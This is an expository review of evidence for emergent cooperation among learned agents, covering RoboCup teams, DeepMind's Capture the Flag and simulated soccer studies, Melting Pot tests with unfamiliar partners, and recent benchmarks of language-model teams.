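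B-Human's teamwork resembles CMUnited's locker-room agreement. The team selects a tactic, which defines the roles, and each robot works out its own role from what its teammates send. The programmers can change this behavior quickly. To avoid a penalty for touching the ball twice after a free kick, they added a rule that briefly makes another robot the likely next player to go to the ball. A learned strategy might have needed retraining. But for an exhibition match with 11 robots per side, the programmers had to write a new strategy and a faster way of assigning positions, whereas the FTW agents could play in somewhat larger teams without retraining.

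B-Human averaged 9.2 goals scored and 0.4 conceded per game before the final, then won the final 6–0, according to DFKI, the German research center that helps run the team. These are impressive results for programmed teamwork with learned movement, but they don't show that learned teamwork would have done worse, since the runner-up also programmed its strategy. RoboCup teams also aren't independent examples of what works, because many of them share code. Invic's *Software Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the small-size champion built its software on B-Human's framework, and Röfer and colleagues count at least 35 teams that have used B-Human's code.

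Tsinghua Hephaestus has been the most explicit about what its approach lacks. In *Tsinghua Hephaestus 2026 Team Description Paper*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit learned movement and vision for the team's 2025 title, but list "weak collaboration among multiple robots" among its limitations. They blame the narrow range of situations in training and the limited information the robots receive. They planned to combine human demonstrations with reinforcement learning for several robots at once, but had only begun these experiments by the time of the paper.

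## Whether the behaviour that emerges is cooperation

Programmers who write a team's strategy know why one robot stays back when another goes forward. Nobody wrote a strategy for the Capture the Flag agents, so researchers had to judge from the agents' play whether they were cooperating. This is difficult because two strong players who ignore each other can look like a good team.

### What would count as evidence

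Suppose one agent takes the opposing flag while its teammate guards the home base. The guard may do this in every match, whatever the other agent does. It may have gone home because the on-screen display showed its team's flag in danger, and would have done so without a teammate. Or it may have stayed because the other agent went forward, and would have attacked if the other agent had stayed. The guard's behaviour depends on its teammate's only in the last case.

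Recordings of ordinary matches can't easily separate these explanations, because the teammate's position changes along with everything else. An experiment can do so by changing only the teammate.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Each player does well alone | Give the player a partner that acts at random | The pair loses only what the old partner contributed by itself |
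| Both players react to the same situation | Move the teammate and leave everything else as it was | The player does the same as before |
| The player responds to its teammate | Move the teammate and leave everything else as it was | The player does something different, and the team benefits |

The predator study of 2026 used a version of the first test by measuring whether a pair performs better than its members do separately. A player's response to its teammate must benefit the team to count as cooperation, because a player that keeps getting in its teammate's way is also responding to it. Cooperation counts as emergent only if no designer programmed it or rewarded it directly.

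### Behavior clusters in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for recurring behavior without deciding in advance what to look for. They recorded 1,000 matches for each type of agent, in which two copies of the agent played two scripted bots of medium strength. They cut the matches into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent could see its teammate, which room it was in and who held each flag.

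One neural network compressed the 1,680 facts in each clip into 128 numbers, and another learned to rebuild the clip from those numbers. Clips with similar numbers therefore showed similar play. A statistical model sorted 400,000 clips into 32 behaviour clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters and the facts that described each step, but not the behaviours.

Many of the clusters were easy to interpret. In one, which the researchers called opponent base camping, an agent waited in the opposing base for a new flag to appear. Agents learned to do this early in training. About halfway through, they followed teammates very often, but they mostly stopped later, and toward the end they defended their home base more. The mix of behaviors among human players was closest to that of the agents after 200,000 matches, less than halfway through training, so the agents played less like humans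 as they improved further.

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) suggest that the agents came to follow their teammates less because they learned to cooperate in "a more complementary manner". This is plausible, since two players in the same place can't attack and defend at once. But the agents' penalty for an opposing capture also doubled during training, which gave each agent a reason to guard the base whatever its teammate was doing.

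The frequency of each player's behaviour can't establish whether the players are cooperating. Suppose two players each spend 40% of a match at home. If they choose independently, exactly one of them is at home 48% of the time, and both are there 16% of the time. If they divide the work so that they never guard together, exactly one is at home 80% of the time, although each player's own total is still 40%. Counts of how often one player defends while the other attacks would be more informative, but both could still be reacting to the same display.

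The clusters have a similar weakness, because they describe where players were and what happened, but not why. A clip of two agents running down a corridor toward the same flag could look much like a clip of one agent following the other.

### Fetching flags without opponents

The researchers' most direct test of cooperation was fetch, a version of Capture the Flag without opponents. Pairs of identical agents played 10,000 matches on new indoor maps.

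| Pair | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| FTW agents trained only on fetch | 44 |
| FTW agents | 37 |
| Agents trained only on fetch, without the two-speed network | 30 |
| FTW agents without the two-speed network | 23 |
| Population-trained agents with Quake's points | 14 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Self-play agents with Quake's points | 9 |

The standard FTW pair captured a flag about every eight seconds, and the self-play pair about every 33 seconds. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that the full agent had learned a coordination strategy that the reduced versions had not. The two-speed network added 14 flags per match whether or not the agents had trained on fetch, so its benefit did not depend on having opponents.

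A high score requires the two players' movements to fit together, but neither player has to pay attention to the other. Suppose the run between the bases takes 10 seconds each way, and both players follow a simple rule: take the flag home if you have it, and otherwise go to the other base and wait. Both arrive after 10 seconds, and one takes the flag home. As soon as it scores, a new flag appears for the player who is waiting. They then take turns and together capture 29 flags in five minutes, while a player alone would capture 15.

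The fetch scores are therefore good evidence that the agents' habits work well together, but weak evidence that either agent adapts to its partner. A lone FTW agent's score would have shown how much the second agent added. Pairing an agent with a partner that took a different route or sometimes dropped out would have helped show whether the agent changed its own play.

### Teams of humans and agents

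Ad hoc teamwork means playing well with teammates never met in training. Jaderberg and colleagues trained for this by pairing each agent with many different partners, and then tested the agents with humans. In the main tournament, humans beat a team of two FTW agents only when a human player had an agent as a partner, and then in only 5% of matches. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

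The result shows that an agent could still contribute alongside a stranger, but a strong player who ignores its partner also contributes. Adding the two players' ratings predicts about the same win rate, so the 5% figure is no evidence that agents and humans played better or worse together than their separate abilities would suggest.

The survey in which participants rated agents as more collaborative than humans addresses the question more directly. Nobody had told the participants which players were agents, so they weren't just reacting to the label. Their ratings are evidence that the agents were good to play with. However, a teammate who often captures the flag may seem collaborative just because it is good at the game, and the human teammates were strangers who couldn't talk. Comparing ratings of agents and humans who captured the same number of flags would have reduced the first problem.

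### Riedl's objection

Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor who specializes in artificial intelligence, argued that the agents "are not really collaborating" because they are "merely responding to what is happening in the game" and don't exchange messages as human players do. The quoted words come from a paraphrase of his view in the New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (May 30, 2019).

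Whether teammates exchange messages is a poor test of whether they are collaborating. The robot soccer team CMUnited changed formation together without talking, and human pairs in DeepMind's main tournament had to play in silence. Messages also don't guarantee good teamwork. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested teams of language models that could chat while they worked. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four main models, about 44 per task, but came third in tasks completed, with 36%.

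The claim that the agents only respond to the game is harder to answer. The best reply is that a teammate is part of the game, so responding to a teammate is one way of responding to the game. Human players also read a teammate's intentions from movement. If an agent changes its plan because its teammate has picked up the flag, and the change helps the team, it is hard to see what a message would add.

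In reply to The New York Times, Jaderberg pointed to base camping, in which an agent waits in the opposing base for the next flag, and said "that is only possible if it is relying on its teammates". Waiting does help only if a teammate brings the current flag home. But the agent may have learned that waiting usually works, without checking what its current teammate is doing. If it kept waiting with a partner that never captured a flag, it would be following a habit that relies on teammates in general, whereas giving up and going to help would be a response to that partner.

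The Capture the Flag paper also describes a more convincing example of cooperation. Agents learned to race to the opposing base when a teammate was about to capture a flag, so that they would be there when the next flag appeared. The timing depends on the teammate's progress, and one neuron tracked whether the teammate had the flag. This is the best sign in the paper that one agent acted on what another was doing, although the researchers didn't test whether that neuron affected the agent's choices.

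Riedl also said that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple". The professional testers' wins on a fixed map give this some support, because the testers relied on a plan they had talked through. The agents had no way to plan together before a match, however well they responded to each other during it.

### Rewards for a teammate's success

By design, three of each FTW agent's rewards were for its teammate's successes, so the training rewarded cooperation in at least some form.

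Rewarding an agent when its teammate makes a capture doesn't mean that the researchers rewarded the behaviors they later found. Any team game rewards all the players when the team wins, and this reward does much the same thing earlier. An agent still had to discover whether to help by following, guarding or staying out of the way. A reward for standing near the teammate would have specified the behavior itself.

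The teammate rewards also matter more for some behaviors than for others. Even a selfish agent has a reason to camp in the opposing base, because it can expect to pick up the next flag itself. An agent that escorts a flag carrier has less to gain, apart from a chance to tag opponents, so escorting probably depended more on the reward for the teammate's capture.

The fetch results fit this view. The agents trained only on fetch received one point for picking up a flag and one for capturing it. If an agent earned those points only for its own successes, as the description suggests, a pair can reach 44 flags per match without any reward for helping. A fuller test would train a population for normal matches with the three teammate rewards set to zero. None of the reduced versions did this, since even Quake's own scheme gives five points for a teammate's capture.

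### Moving the teammate in simulated soccer

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), a soccer study from the same company, came closer to the test that Capture the Flag lacked. It trained a population of 32 independent learners to play two against two. Each player could accelerate, turn and jump, and received 93 numbers instead of an image, including its teammate's position and speed. Partners and opponents changed at random from match to match.

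Players earned rewards for goals, for moving toward the ball and for the ball's speed toward the opposing goal, and lost reward for conceding. The researchers describe the two movement rewards as simple individual rewards that do not themselves encourage cooperation. This makes it easier to judge whether cooperation emerged than it is with the FTW agents' table, although a player also benefits from the ball's speed when its teammate kicked it.

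At first, both teammates chased the ball. Later they spent more time at least five meters apart. The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than 10 meters rose sharply, until they were as common as interceptions over that distance. Spreading out is weak evidence of cooperation by itself, because selection was also reducing the reward for moving toward the ball, which would move teammates apart even if neither responded to the other.

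Liu and colleagues therefore measured how much a player's choices depended on its teammate, which they called counterfactual policy divergence. At each step, they replaced the teammate's position in the player's input with 10 other possible positions and left the rest unchanged. The measure can be written as

D = (1/10) Σ_k D_KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_k) )

where π is the player's policy, o is the real observation and o_k is the observation with the teammate in the k-th alternative position. D is zero if the player would act the same wherever its teammate was. For a simplified example, suppose a player kicks left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If moving the teammate changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence for that position is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53.

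The ball had a strong influence early in training. The teammate's influence began to grow after about five billion steps, as the players started to spread out, and it was larger than either opponent's. The humanoid players that Liu and colleagues trained two years later also learned to respond to the ball long before they responded to other players.

Only the teammate's position changed, so this is good evidence that the players weren't just reacting to a shared situation. The researchers could apply the measure only to a player without memory, because changing one observation doesn't change a player's memory of earlier ones. The measure also doesn't distinguish helpful responses from harmful ones.

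The researchers also tested whether the response was useful. They gave one player the ball, put both opponents in front of it and placed its teammate on the left or the right, with 100 trials for each side. After five billion training steps, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate was. It completed no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while the opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56 passes, and the opponents made 24 and 27 interceptions. In one case, the two players exchanged passes to get around the opponents.

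The two tests together are the strongest evidence here of emergent cooperation among independent learners. Each player's choices depended on its teammate, and players passed much more often in a situation designed to make passing useful. But the players received their teammate's exact position at every step, so the study doesn't show that players who have to find each other in images would do the same.

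### Robots that leave the ball to a teammate

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* is mainly about training robots to play one against one, but it also reports preliminary experiments with two against two. In these, a player did not approach the ball if its teammate was closer, which the paper calls "a simple form of collaboration". This fits the third explanation, because the player's choice depends on where its teammate is. The players also became less agile, and the paper gives no figures for how often they left the ball alone.

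Their one-against-one tests show how they could have checked the result. In all 10 trials with an opponent at the ball, the robot first moved to block a possible shot. In 10 other trials, with the opponent away from the ball, the robot went straight to it. The opponent's position therefore changed the robot's route. The same test with a teammate would show whether a robot leaves the ball to a closer partner or is just slow to approach it.

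*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes more elaborate behavior among four-legged robots. During training with two attackers against one defender, one attacker waited and drew the defender closer, in what the researchers call a coordinated attack. The waiting may have been deliberate, but an attacker that was merely slow to act could also draw in a defender. The case for a deliberate lure would be much stronger if the attacker waited less often when it had no teammate to pass to.

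### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Players who train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Liu and colleagues suspected something similar when players with memory did worse against outside teams than players without it. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a large set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. An agent can practice in a game without limit, but the test includes players it has never encountered.

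In some tests, most of the players come from the group being tested and a few are strangers. In others, the agent is a newcomer among strangers and has to adapt to their way of playing. The agents learn from small images of 88 × 88 pixels, which show the part of the game around them from above. Their score is

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the average return of the players being tested, leaving out the strangers. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns among the agents in the comparison. These often belong to an agent that acts at random and one that trained directly on the test.

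A mining game in the expanded version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), shows how such a test can reveal that a player is responding to others. The game has two kinds of ore. A player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold gives a reward of 8 to each of two players, but only if exactly two mine it within three steps. A newcomer should mine gold when the strangers do, but stick to iron when they mine only iron. In the hardest scenario, only one of the five strangers mines gold, and the newcomer has to work out which one by watching.

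The expanded version has more than 50 games and 250 tests. The trained agents scored higher than an agent that acted at random in most games, but only about the same in several, including a cooking game and a paintball version of Capture the Flag. In one cooking test, the random agent did better than every trained agent. The strangers were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered.

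These results show that success with familiar partners is poor evidence of ad hoc teamwork. They leave open whether the FTW agents would have failed with strangers, because Agapiou and colleagues tested standard learning methods without much tuning and included no FTW agents.

Fixed roles caused some of the failures. Leibo and colleagues also tested teams of copies of a single agent. In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, one type of agent did well with its training partners but badly with copies of itself, because some of the agents had learned specialized jobs and relied on others to do the rest. The FTW agents were partly protected against this because their partners changed every match, so a player that could only defend would sometimes have been paired with another defender.

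In both versions of Melting Pot, agents that shared all their rewards did worse on average than agents that kept their own. Shared rewards make credit assignment harder, and some agents had learned only to cooperate, so selfish strangers could exploit them. But in a game where players must clean a river for food to grow, only the agents with shared rewards did significantly better than random.

An agent that scores low isn't always a bad partner. Leibo and colleagues found that strangers earned more on average when they played with agents that shared rewards. The exceptions included the cooking games, where those agents had not learned the skills needed to help.

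### Results since 2025

Researchers still use Melting Pot to study how agents play with unfamiliar teammates. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for example, trains agents on five of its games and reserves a sixth for testing. Many newer studies instead test language models, which receive text and do not learn the game through millions of practice matches. Their results can't show how agents trained independently from pixels would behave, but these studies also examine whether individual ability leads to teamwork.

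*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that built on an earlier Melting Pot competition. Some agents did very well in particular situations, but few did well across different settings and partners. Those few tended to be good at persuading others, following social norms and adapting.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives a clearer example of the gap between ability and cooperation. Groups of 10 copies of the same model played 20 rounds of a task in which they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across eight models, general ability was almost uncorrelated with performance in the task (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

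The language-model teams in *AgentWorld* completed 50% to 100% of survival tasks, depending on the model, but at most 50% of the tasks that required close coordination. Stronger models than the four tested were available by September 2026, so the exact figures may be out of date. The difference between the two kinds of task is still a good reason not to infer teamwork from a high overall score.

### What engineered teams can show

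In a programmed team, the reason for a player's behavior is in the code. CMUnited's players exchanged roles and changed formation because their locker-room agreement specified when to do so. They acted differently because of their teammates, so this was cooperation, but it was not emergent. Their results against a team with rigid positions and no set plays show that these conventions worked, but not that players could have discovered them on their own.

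Learned and programmed teamwork can look identical to an observer. The two-a-side robots learned to leave the ball to a closer teammate, and the Wisconsin–Austin team that won the 2024 Challenge Shield wrote almost the same rule by hand. The handwritten rule is more predictable and a programmer can check it by reading it, but the learned behaviour is evidence that training can produce the rule without anyone having thought of it.

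Many engineered teams fall between these cases. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that players in layered learning learned to choose passes within a hierarchy that people had defined. Such a player can learn when to pass and to whom, and this is cooperation if the choice depends on the teammate's position and helps the team. The player can't learn a kind of help that the designer left out.

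In Keepaway, the keepers learned a passing tactic for small squares that made good use of their teammates' positions. But the teammates followed a fixed rule for getting open, so they could not learn to move somewhere better once the passer's habits had changed.
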